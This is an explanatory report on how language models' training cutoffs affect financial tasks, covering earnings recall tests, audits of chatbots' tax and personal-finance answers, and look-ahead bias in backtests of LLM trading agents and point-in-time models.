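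Refusals are a poor guide to what a model has stored. In a separate run on questions from January to September 2026, the researchers let the models answer "I don't know". Astra gave that answer 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of its other answers right. When forced to choose on the same questions, it scored 53.8%, which corresponds to having stored about 38% of the answers. Refusing protects a customer, but it could mislead a researcher who takes it as evidence that the model has no information about the period.

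### Earnings recall and earnings forecasts

Li and colleagues then tested whether the boundary matters for financial work. They asked four models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies and compared the answers for results published before S with those for results published after B. They used Qwen2.5-72B, one of the older models, as a control and asked it the same questions. Subtracting Qwen2.5-72B's change between the two periods from each model's change removes some of the effect of harder quarters.

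In the recall test, the models received only the company and the quarter. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the actual figure, whichever was larger. In the forecasting test, they received the company's accounts for the latest four available quarters, its earnings for the same quarter a year earlier, and its guidance, all published before the quarter began. The forecast error is the difference between forecast and actual earnings per share, divided by the share price and shown here in hundredths of a percent.

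| Model | Correct recall, before → after | Forecast error, before → after | Recall change relative to control | Error change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.33% → 31.33% | 13.83 → 30.25 | −46.67 points | −0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.67% → 25.33% | 14.22 → 31.79 | −16.33 points | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.33% → 29.67% | 16.16 → 31.90 | −0.67 points | −1.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.67% → 13.67% | 16.12 → 31.01 | −3.00 points | −3.00 |

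Recall fell for all four models, but only the drops for Sol and Luna are statistically significant relative to the control. Sol still answered 31.33% of the questions after the boundary correctly, although it had probably seen few of those results. When it used documents to forecast the same quarters, 32.33% of its forecasts met the same accuracy standard. Much of the apparent recall after the boundary may therefore be informed guessing.

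Forecast errors roughly doubled, but they rose about as much for the control. The error of a rule that repeats the figure from a year earlier also rose, from 27.33 to 44.82 between Sol's two periods, so the later quarters were harder to forecast in general. None of the four models' errors rose significantly relative to the control, with or without an added sentence telling the models to be as accurate as possible.

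This suggests that remembering results and forecasting from documents are largely separate abilities. Before the boundary, Sol could recall 87.33% of the figures, yet its forecasts for those quarters were close enough only 60.22% of the time, so it can't have been copying the stored answer whenever it had one. Some leakage from memory remains possible. The share of Sol's forecasts that were close enough fell by 7.89 points more than the control's (95% interval from 20.34 points more to 4.67 points less). Luna's fell by 12.33 points more (p = 0.04, before correcting for the many comparisons). All four models lost less accuracy than the control when predicting whether earnings would rise or fall from a year earlier.

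The lesson for a firm is to give the model the accounts rather than rely on its memory of them. But the test doesn't show that forecasting skill lasts indefinitely. Many of the later quarters had begun before the boundary, so the models may have known the business conditions even when they had not seen the results.

### Ranking assets before and after the boundary

The ranking test used 15 stocks and 15 exchange-traded funds in each market. Each month the models received the assets' names, past returns, volatility and trading volumes, and sorted them into three groups of ten by expected return. The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the returns that followed. A score of 1 means the best possible order, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the order tended to be backwards.

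In the US market, the four models' average correlation fell by 0.331 relative to Qwen2.5-72B (p = 0.0049). In China it fell by 0.051, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2482). The pattern held when the researchers measured returns from one trading day earlier, with falls of 0.274 in the US and 0.080 in China.

The loss of a remembered advantage doesn't explain the US result well. The four models' correlation was only 0.047 higher than the control's before the boundary, and 0.284 lower afterwards. The control had no memory of the outcomes in either period, so models that had only lost that memory should have ended up close to it. Most of the fall comes from the newer models doing much worse than the older control.

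Market conditions could explain the fall. For Sol, Luna and Haiku 5.5, the later period is the same three months, July to September 2026, and Qwen3.8's six months include them. If the newer models shared a losing preference during one unusual summer, that could produce a fall of this size. Backtests of trading agents before and after a cutoff have the same problem. The earnings recall test gives much clearer evidence of lost memory, because later market moves don't change a company's reported earnings.

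### Why one date does not fit every company

Language models' knowledge is uneven even for years well before their training cutoff. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies, using 197,011 questions covering 1980 to 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B was right about 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies, but about 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but their accuracy will probably still vary between companies.

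The researchers used logistic regression to relate correct answers to company size, allowing for differences between years. For GPT-4o, a tenfold increase in market value raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.9209, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If the model had a 20% chance of knowing the revenue of a company worth $1 billion, it would have about a 39% chance for one worth $10 billion and a 61% chance for one worth $100 billion.

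Accuracy was also higher for companies with more small investors and more downloads of their official filings. It was slightly lower for companies with harder-to-read filings. An increase of one standard deviation in reading difficulty was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer from GPT-4o. Readability may reflect other differences between companies, such as size, which this regression did not include.

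The models also gave more wrong figures for larger companies. A tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of a wrong number by about 10% for GPT-4o and 21% for Llama-3-70B. Right and wrong answers can both become more common because the models more often give a number. In slides on the study, Shah and colleagues link this to training that rewards a model for answering even when it is uncertain. A user who has seen correct figures for a famous company therefore has reason to keep checking.

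Accuracy also dipped for 2021 and 2022 in every model on the full set of questions, and the researchers do not settle on a cause. A shortage of text about the most recent years could explain both this dip and the gradual declines in *FinCutBench*, where accuracy can start falling months before the boundary.

The boundaries in *FinCutBench* are based largely on prominent material, such as national statistics, market indexes, and the stocks of Apple and JPMorgan Chase. The earnings test also used large companies. A bank that lends to small listed firms should expect its model to contain less knowledge of them, and perhaps for that knowledge to end earlier. To check, the bank would need dated questions about its own borrowers. For many of them, the model may never have answered accurately enough for a decline to appear.

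## Audits of chatbots on tax and personal finance

Dated questions test what a model has stored. They usually have one right answer and are asked with search switched off. People tend to ask chatbots open questions, such as how to work out capital gains tax, and the chatbot may search the web before it answers. Research by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16% of consumers use AI to help with their personal finances, with higher use in complex areas such as investing and tax planning. In the US, 26% of people in an Adobe poll cited by CBS News were using AI to file their 2025 tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

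Several organisations have audited public chatbots by asking them financial questions and grading the answers. These audits are good at finding errors that customers could encounter, but much less useful for measuring how often customers encounter them or how many of the errors come from old data.

### Four audits and their sponsors

The largest audit is *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advisers. The New York Times had chatbots work out tax returns, and The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) carries the Times article. The UK consumer organisation Which? tested free tools on common money questions. Greenberg's *Brits Turn to AI Chatbots for Financial Advice* describes a test of chatbots' investment advice run by PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site.

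| Audit | Tools | Questions | Marking | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, September 2026 | 18 models, free and paid, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot | 121, each asked five times | An answer passed only if it contained every required point | Sells AI software to financial advisers |
| New York Times, March 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok | 8 fictional cases from the tax-filing service TaxSlayer | Error in the refund or tax owed | Is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright |
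| Which?, 2026 | Free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, plus Google's AI Overviews | 15, chosen from search trends | Up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility | Sells memberships that include money guidance |
| PsyFi Money | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini, Google AI Mode, Grok | Investment questions and the prices of 50 cryptocurrencies | Index out of 100, combining seven measures | Runs a comparison site |

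Press reports give the number of models in Saturn's test as either 17 or 18. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), Saturn tested 18 models but left one out of the headline figures because its developer had retired it.

Saturn's customers are more than 750 advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for clients, so the company gains if the public distrusts general-purpose chatbots. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that Saturn would launch a new product for these firms in September, the month the audit came out. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how Saturn marked the answers, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

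### What the scores measure

The 17 models in Saturn's audit passed 43% of the time on average. They passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

To pass, an answer needed every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a model could score badly even if most of what it wrote was right. A model that got each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a question with eight points 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time and one with twenty points 12% of the time. These rates match Saturn's averages, but the example is only illustrative because press accounts don't say how many points a question had. Incomplete answers made up more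 than half of the failures. Leaving out a deadline can cost the user money, but it is a different error from stating a false rule.

The free Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst in Saturn's test, failing 82% of the time. In the *FinCutBench* tests, its knowledge ended in February 2025, about a year and a half before the audit. Outdated knowledge may explain some of its failures, but Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so comparing it with newer, larger ones can't isolate the effect of old data.

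Total scores in the Which? test ranged from 68% for Gemini to 60% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Accuracy counted for only a fifth of the total, and Gemini's lead over second-placed Copilot is equivalent to scoring about 30 points higher on one of the 15 questions. Rankings also change quickly. Perplexity came first in the previous Which? test, in November 2025, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. Google fairly objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, but the chatbots still made the errors.

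PsyFi Money's index is harder to interpret because it combines accuracy with other criteria, such as jargon and friendliness to beginners. As a result, Grok and Google AI Mode came last overall even though they gave the most accurate cryptocurrency prices, with average errors of 0.48% and 0.71%. Claude came second despite a serious mistake about regulation.

The New York Times measured errors in dollars. The four chatbots it tested got the refund or the tax owed wrong by more than $2,000 on average, and they still made calculation errors when they had all the necessary forms. The most advanced models did better when the testers sorted every figure by the official document it belonged to. The average doesn't show what caused the errors, because a single outdated deduction limit or a figure on the wrong line can cost a household more than $2,000.

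Asking a chatbot each question once also doesn't reliably show what the next user will see. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock found that three services got many clear-cut tax questions right but gave inconsistent answers when asked again. Auditors also need to repeat questions when they compare model versions. Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators, reports that Grok gave a wrong answer 17.4% of the time to questions it had previously answered correctly. A rerun of the same version would produce roughly that figure if the model's errors were random and it was right about 83% of the time.

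None of the four audits published scores for human advisers on the same questions. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares models with professional advisers and reports that most of the models recommended safer portfolios, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years. This is a difference in judgement about risk, so it provides little evidence about outdated facts.

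### Sorting the printed errors

Besides giving outdated and invented answers, chatbots make reasoning errors, in which they have the right facts but calculate wrongly or apply a rule to the wrong case. Each audit includes only a few examples. The fullest accounts of Saturn's audit are Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*, AiF's *Saturn* and CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok допускают ошибки в финансовых советах* (2026), which repeats reporting from the Financial Times.

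| Error | Tool | Audit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax rates from before October 2024 | Copilot, Google AI Overviews | Which? | Outdated |
| Referral to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists | ChatGPT | Which? | Outdated |
| A savings product that does not exist | ChatGPT | Which? | Invented, unless a bank once sold it |
| Wrong savings rates | Copilot | Which? | Unclear |
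| US insurance practice, for a user who had not named a country | ChatGPT, Gemini | Which? | Reasoning |
| Graduates can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad | Claude | Saturn | Invented |
| Stop paying rent and council tax to clear a costly loan | Not named | Saturn | Reasoning |
| A mortgage payment holiday does not affect a credit score | Gemini | Saturn | Unclear |
| A pension tax mistake that could cost £17,500 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Saturn | Unclear |
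| Wrong refunds and tax bills | All four chatbots | New York Times | Mostly reasoning, according to the article |
| Binance is registered with the FCA | Claude | PsyFi Money | Unclear |
| Wrong cryptocurrency prices | Five of the six tools | PsyFi Money | Unclear |

The capital gains error is the clearest example of an outdated answer. On October 30, 2024, the UK raised the main capital gains tax rates on shares from 10% and 20% to 18% and 24%. A basic-rate taxpayer who relied on the old rate would set aside £1,000 for a taxable gain of £10,000 but owe £1,800.

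Gemini's claim about mortgage payment holidays may reflect an outdated rule rather than a simple error. During the pandemic, UK lenders agreed not to record emergency payment holidays as missed payments on credit files. Without Gemini's exact words or the sources it used, we cannot tell whether it was repeating advice from 2020.

CNews and AiF also mention that models ignored forthcoming tax changes. The answers may have been outdated because Parliament passed the changes after the models' training ended, or the models may have failed to apply changes in their training data to the right tax year. The press accounts don't name the changes, so either explanation is possible.

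When PsyFi Money asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency in 2026, Claude described Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, as registered with the FCA. In 2021, the FCA had ordered Binance to stop regulated activities in the UK. Greenberg and Raconteur both use the phrase "outdated or incorrect" when discussing the error, without specifying which it was.

The order applied to Binance Markets Limited, a UK company in the group that held FCA authorisation. The FCA said at the time that no other Binance company had any UK authorisation, registration or licence. Claude's claim would be outdated if it referred to the UK company's earlier position, but it was never true if it referred to the exchange that a beginner would actually use. The second reading seems more natural, though neither account quotes Claude's sentence. Either way, a more recent training cutoff would probably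 not have prevented the error, because any model in use in 2026 would have been trained on years of text about the order.

It is even harder to tell whether a wrong price is outdated or invented. Nearly any figure within a cryptocurrency's past trading range was its price at some moment, so an invented price can match an old one by accident. A few outdated prices could also produce an average error as large as Gemini's 765%. If a coin has lost 99% of its value, its former price is 9,900% too high. Four such errors in 50 prices would bring the average error to 792%, even if the other 46 prices were correct.

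Saturn is the only one of the four to publish the share of failures of each type. Randall reports that out-of-date regulatory guidance accounted for 2.3% of failures and fabricated rules for 6.1%. If each failure has one label, these shares equal about 1.3% and 3.5% of all answers.

The 2.3% figure probably underestimates the share of errors that come from old data. Randall's categories add up to 63.9% of failures, and the remainder could include old figures that Saturn counted as wrong numbers. The share also depends on how many questions concerned recently changed rules. If only 10 of the 121 did, outdated answers on 1.3% of the whole test would mean the models gave outdated answers to those ten about 16% of the time. An audit could measure this by recording when each question's answer last changed and checking every wrong answer against the earlier correct answers.

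### How a chatbot with web search can give an old rule

The two tools that quoted old capital gains rates both draw on the web. Google's AI Overviews summarise search results, and Microsoft told Which? that Copilot combines several web sources into one response. Even with web search, a tool can still give an outdated rule, and the failure can occur at more than one stage.

A chatbot may answer without searching the web. OpenAI told Which? that its own tests with search enabled gave different results from those in the audit. ChatGPT may therefore have recommended the defunct pensions service from what it learned in training, though OpenAI's reply doesn't establish this.

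When the chatbot does search, it may find an old page. The 10% and 20% rates had applied since 2016, so eight years of articles repeat them. Official sites also have to keep old figures for earlier tax years, as Caroline Bruckner said of the IRS. The UK change took effect in the middle of a tax year, so a correct official page for 2024–25 has to show both the old rates, for sales before October 30, and the new rates, for later sales. A chatbot that leaves out the dates can therefore give the wrong rate while citing an accurate page.

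Language models can also misread current documents. Julie Siegel, a former US Treasury official, told CBS News that the heading "No tax on overtime" on an IRS form might lead a model to conclude wrongly that all overtime pay is tax-free. Newer documents wouldn't fix this kind of reasoning error.

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, answers only from about 80,000 pages of official guidance and scored 90% for accuracy in final testing, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. But LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that it told the tax expert Dan Neidle that the tax-free childcare scheme has no upper income limit. Parents lose eligibility above an income of £100,000.

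A wrong rule can look well supported when other websites copy it. In *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*, Rees describes how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, investigated wrong value-added tax deadlines in AI summaries. HMRC traced the error to one website. Other sites had copied it, and it had spread on social media before AI tools picked it up.

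The mistake seems to have been the claim that a deadline falling on a weekend moves to the next working day, which is described in Polish Express' *AI źle podpowiada, podatnik kary płaci... Jakie najczęstsze błędy popełniają podatnicy?*. Neither account suggests that this was a former rule, but an old rule would spread in the same way and would start with more copies. HMRC has since set up an alert system to steer language models towards its guidance, and says they now give the correct information. These audits don't include the controlled tests needed to show whether dated documents make answers more reliable.

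### Harm to customers

There appears to be no public record of a loss, upheld complaint, penalty or court ruling resulting from an outdated chatbot answer. The closest example is from Kathryn Boyd, who runs a fashion business in Ireland. By her own account to the Guardian, she asked ChatGPT about her self-employed tax and it used an out-of-date code. The AI Incident Database's entry doesn't link this to a financial loss. HMRC said that the wrong VAT deadlines could have led to penalties, but Rees doesn't name any business that received one.

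The British rulings that mention chatbots concern invented cases. Infobae's *Reino Unido enviará "embajadores digitales" a Reddit para frenar los consejos erróneos* (2026) reports that in 2023 a tax tribunal upheld a £3,265 penalty against Felicity Harber for failing to report a capital gain. She had supported her appeal with nine court decisions that did not exist, probably from ChatGPT. Bradley and Spurr's *The Age Of AI Advisers?* describes HMRC v Gunnarson, in which a taxpayer cited fictitious cases while trying to keep a £13,000 grant, and lost. Both disputes with HMRC began before the taxpayer cited invented cases, so the chatbot did not cause the original penalty or the demand for repayment.

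Harm from outdated answers is much harder to see than invented cases, which a judge can easily expose because nobody can find them in the law reports. When a tax rule has become more generous, a person who follows the old one pays too much and may never find out. When a rate has gone up, HMRC may notice the shortfall, but the taxpayer has little reason to mention where the wrong figure came from. The source may become easier to trace, because according to LBC's *Can HMRC look into your AI chat history?*, HMRC is set to gain a power to request records of AI help with a tax return where it has a lawful basis.

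Mondaq's *Wrong Advice, Right Penalty?* reports a 2026 decision, Hill v HMRC, about two pension scheme administrators who followed incorrect professional advice. The Upper Tribunal upheld their penalties because they had accepted the advice without checking or questioning it. The case did not involve AI, but a taxpayer who acted on an unchecked chatbot answer would probably find it at least as hard to claim a reasonable excuse.

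Complaint records are also unlikely to fill the gap, because chatbot users lack the protection that comes with regulated advice. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* confirms that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, recommended a study of how far consumers rely on these tools and what harm may follow. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) gives a proposed timetable of three to six months, which would place the study between October 2026 and January 2027. To show how much harm comes from old data, the study would need to record the answers people received and the dates they acted on them.

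## Backtests of language models before and after the training cutoff

Investment firms usually judge a trading strategy by a backtest, a simulation of the trades it would have made on past data. If a language model's training data run to 2023 and the simulated trades take place in 2021, the data may include what happened next, which can make the model look better than it is. This inflation of backtest results is called look-ahead bias.

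Suppose a strategy uses a language model to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. In a backtest, the model recalls a fraction m of the outcomes from its training data and predicts a fraction a of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is m + (1 − m)a. If m = 20% and a = 52%, its backtest accuracy is 61.6%. In live trading the model has no outcomes to recall, so its accuracy drops to 52%.

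Look-ahead bias can also hide how a strategy performs when markets change. A strategy built on a pattern that broke down in 2022 should lose money in a simulation of that year. But if the model running the strategy has memorized which stocks fell in 2022, it may sell them before they fall, and the backtest won't show the weakness.

### Five trading agents in two half-years

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents, programs that use a language model to read prices, news and company data and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. They traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, before the cutoff, and in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, after it. The researchers chose these half-years because the market rose by similar amounts, 13.79% and 13.35%.

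The backtests measured total returns and Sharpe ratios. A Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, so for the same average profit, steadier returns give a higher ratio.

| Agent | Fall in Sharpe ratio | Fall in total return | Predictions unchanged after altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | between the extremes | 71.85% (largest) | 82% |
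| QuantAgent | 51.48% (smallest) | between the extremes | 78% |
| FinAgent | between the extremes | between the extremes | 72% |
| FinCON | 62.23% (largest) | between the extremes | 71% |
| TradingAgents | 55.68% | 50.18% (smallest) | 69% |

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff, but its own results don't support this. An agent whose Sharpe ratio falls by 55% still has 45% of it. In a later test from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents earned more than buying and holding on all six assets tested, including 59.28% against 27.81% on Nvidia. FinMem did worse than buying and holding on Apple, Tesla, BYD and Tencent. One year of results on six well-known assets can't establish skill, but the agents did not all fail.

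### Do the agents use what they remember?

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the agents respond to their inputs. The researchers took 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023 for each of ten large US stocks. They removed or changed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered indicators such as price-earnings ratios. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agents were reciting memorised outcomes.

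But an agent can repeat its prediction for reasons other than recall. If an agent predicts "buy" 80% of the time and "sell" and "hold" 10% each, two unrelated predictions would agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). All the dates are also before the cutoff, so the test can't show whether the agents respond more to their inputs when they have nothing to recall. The shares of unchanged predictions also fit poorly with the fall in Sharpe ratios. QuantAgent had the second-highest share but the smallest fall, while FinCON had the second-lowest share and the largest fall.

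There is better evidence that the models had stored the outcomes. Li, Zeng and colleagues put 2,000 questions about prices and market reactions in the same 18 months to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of news events, with partial credit for near misses. But a model can store a result without using it in a forecast, as GPT-5.6 Sol's earnings forecasts suggested.

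To measure how memorised outcomes affect accuracy, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2020 to 2022. They then tested both on the first half of 2022, a period included in the training data. Qwen's accuracy rose from 51.61% to 72.16% and Llama's from 54.73% to 76.52%. On unseen data, Qwen's accuracy fell by 21.53% of its earlier level and Llama's by 18.06%.

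Training on outcomes can add more than 20 points to accuracy in a backtest while making real forecasts worse. But the experiment trained small models intensively on data about a few stocks, whereas GPT-4o learned from a vast range of text, so we can't use the result to estimate how much of the agents' profit in 2021 came from memory.

The paper's proposed remedy, FactFin, has the language model write trading rules as code instead of making each decision itself. Software then searches for rules whose decisions change when the inputs change. With FactFin, only 24% to 34% of decisions stayed the same after the researchers altered the inputs. This is weak evidence that FactFin reduces leakage, because the software had selected the rules partly on this measure.

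### What else changed between 2021 and 2024

The fall in Sharpe ratios may have causes other than the models having no memory of the period after their training cutoff. Two half-years with the same index return can differ in volatility, in which stocks lead the market, and in how quickly prices react to news. An agent that does well when many stocks rise together may do badly when a few large companies produce most of the gain.

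Half a year is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over T years is roughly 1/√T. That is about 1.4 for half a year, and about 2 for the difference between two half-years. A fall from 2.0 to 0.9, or 55%, would be only about half a standard error. The five agents aren't five independent tests either, since they used the same model and traded the same stocks in the same months.

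A control model would help show whether results fell because the market changed or because the model could no longer recall outcomes. A model trained on data through 2025 could recall outcomes from both periods, so if the same agents had a similar fall in results when using it, the market would be the more likely cause. *FinCutBench*'s ranking test used an older model as a control, and most of the fall in that test seemed to come from something other than lost memory.

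Another study shows that comparing results before and after the cutoff can be misleading. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to classify news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a stock. A one-step improvement in the classification predicted a next-day return 0.21% higher before the model's December 2023 cutoff and 0.436% higher in 2024, after the cutoff. The study also found signs that memory had helped the earlier forecasts, so the smaller figure before the cutoff should not be read as evidence that memory hurt them.

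### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao and colleagues looked for those signs by comparing headlines within the same period. They gave Llama only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the stock had closed up or down that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the probability that the model gives to the two definite answers:

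LAP = P(up) + P(down).

On July 28, 2020, news broke that Kodak would receive a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The stock traded up about 318% the next day. When asked about July 29 without any mention of the loan, Llama gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest includes the Kodak headline and the model answers "good", nobody can tell whether the answer comes from the headline or from memory.

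LAP measures how readily the model gives an answer, even a wrong one, so a further test compared P(up) − P(down) with actual returns. The difference predicted returns in the half of the sample with higher LAP, but not in the other half. LAP was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company dates before the cutoff, and below 0.0001 for all 7,806 company dates tested in 2024.

The main test asks whether headline classifications predict returns better when LAP is high. Let S be the classification, scored +1, 0 or −1. Using 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the researchers fitted

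next-day return = company effect + date effect + φS + ηLAP + δ(S × LAP).

A one-step change in S then predicts a change in return of φ + δLAP. The estimates were φ = 0.141% and δ = 0.162%, so the effect is 0.141% with no recall (LAP = 0) and 0.303% with full recall of the outcome (LAP = 1). If the whole difference comes from memory, removing memory's contribution would lower the average effect from 0.21% to 0.141%, or by about a third.

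The one-third estimate may be too high. LAP was highest in 2020, when stocks were volatile and the press covered them heavily. Headlines from such periods may predict larger price moves even when a model has no memory of what happened. The company and date effects remove differences in average returns, but not differences in how strongly returns respond to news.

The check on 2024 data doesn't show which explanation is right. The extra effect of LAP was no longer statistically significant, as expected if memory caused it, but LAP varied so little in 2024 that the test would probably have found no significant effect under either explanation. A more informative test would be whether headlines in 2024 still worked better for companies that had high LAP in earlier years.

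The bias also depends on the task. Gao and colleagues repeated the test with earnings calls, using Llama to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later. Only 2.1% of the company quarters had an LAP above 0.5. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the effect of the model's prediction by about 12%, compared with 32% for headlines.

### When memory of a company hurts

A model's knowledge of a company can also distort its judgment of a headline. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news, with and without the company's name. Their software replaced names and well-known products with "Blahblahblah". A simulated portfolio bought stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news, a bet that their prices would fall.

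The table shows average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, before trading costs. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the web, companies of all sizes | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| From the web, companies of all sizes | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
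| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Removing company names from the headlines raised returns both before and after the cutoff. It should have lowered returns before the cutoff, because it makes outcomes harder to recall. Glasserman and Lin attribute the increase to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the reading of the headline.

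One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan's stock when the headline included the company's name and good when the name was hidden. The stock rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal failed six months later and the stock fell 15%. The model may have drawn on training data about the later failure, which was misleading for a one-day trade.

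The comparison measures only the net effect of removing names. A large gain from recalled returns and a slightly larger loss from distraction would produce the same result as two small effects. Glasserman and Lin suggest that most of the distraction came from knowledge of later events, because the difference was no longer significant after the cutoff. But the period after the cutoff had only 314 trading days, and the difference for S&P 500 companies was wider than before the cutoff.

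Removing a company's name from a headline doesn't always hide the company's identity. One altered headline still mentioned the game *Halo Infinite*, which would identify Microsoft to many readers and probably to a language model. The results are also specific to GPT-3.5. A larger model may recall more returns or be better at ignoring irrelevant facts, and either could change the results.

### Models trained only on earlier text

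A point-in-time model avoids the problem by learning only from data that existed before a stated date, so its predictions for later dates can't draw on what happened then. Researchers have built several families of such models, usually with a version, or vintage, for each year.

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, whose vintages go back to 1999, and ChronoBERT, a related family that represents text but doesn't write it. They trained the first ChronoGPT on text from before 2000, then continued training it on newer text, saving a copy for each year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale for their PIT models. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new model from scratch for every year.

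| Family | Weights | Training text | Yearly vintages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion from 2000 to 2024 | 1999–2024 |
| PIT | 1.5 or 4 billion | 170 billion tokens (smaller model) or 1 trillion (larger), in date order | 2013–2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens for each vintage | 2013–2024 |

ChronoGPT's 2024 vintage has had more training than its 2014 vintage, so it may predict better for reasons unrelated to leaked outcomes. DatedGPT's vintages have all had about the same amount of training. DatedGPT dates text by when a web crawler collected it, so its 2015 vintage may contain pages written in the 1990s, but none collected after 2015.

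Teaching these models to follow instructions can reintroduce later knowledge, because people or newer models usually write the training examples. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only content from the source document and common connecting words. This keeps newer facts out, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still favour topics that later became important.

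*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions, and recommends estimating look-ahead bias by comparing them with ordinary models of similar size. The gap in performance would also include any difference in the models' quality. An ordinary model may predict better because it understands headlines better, even if it recalls none of the outcomes.

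Point-in-time models are still weaker than ordinary ones. Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1% on seven language tests, against 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, although they say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little. On one set of school science questions, their model scored 54.4% and Gemma scored 81.8%. In Risk.net's *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, Jeff Shen of the asset manager BlackRock likens training a simple model up to a past date to educating it to high-school level.

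### How much later knowledge adds

Yan and colleagues compared model vintages on 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024. Each model classified the news as good, neutral or bad. In the unbiased test, the previous year's vintage classified each year's headlines, so the 2018 vintage classified those from 2019. In the biased test, the 2024 vintage classified all of them. Both tests used the same headlines and market, which removes the main problem with comparing 2021 and 2024.

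In the table, the return effect is the change in next-day return, in basis points, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the classification. The Sharpe ratios are for a portfolio that each day buys stocks with good news and shorts those with bad news.

| Model | Return effect: previous year's vintage → 2024 vintage | Sharpe ratio: previous year's vintage → 2024 vintage |
|---|---|---|
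| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 → 33.0 | 3.20 → 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 → 5.9 | 0.78 → 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 → 32.7 | 3.37 → 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 → 9.7 | 0.86 → 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 → 0.0 | 0.59 → 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, base | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.18 → 0.18 |

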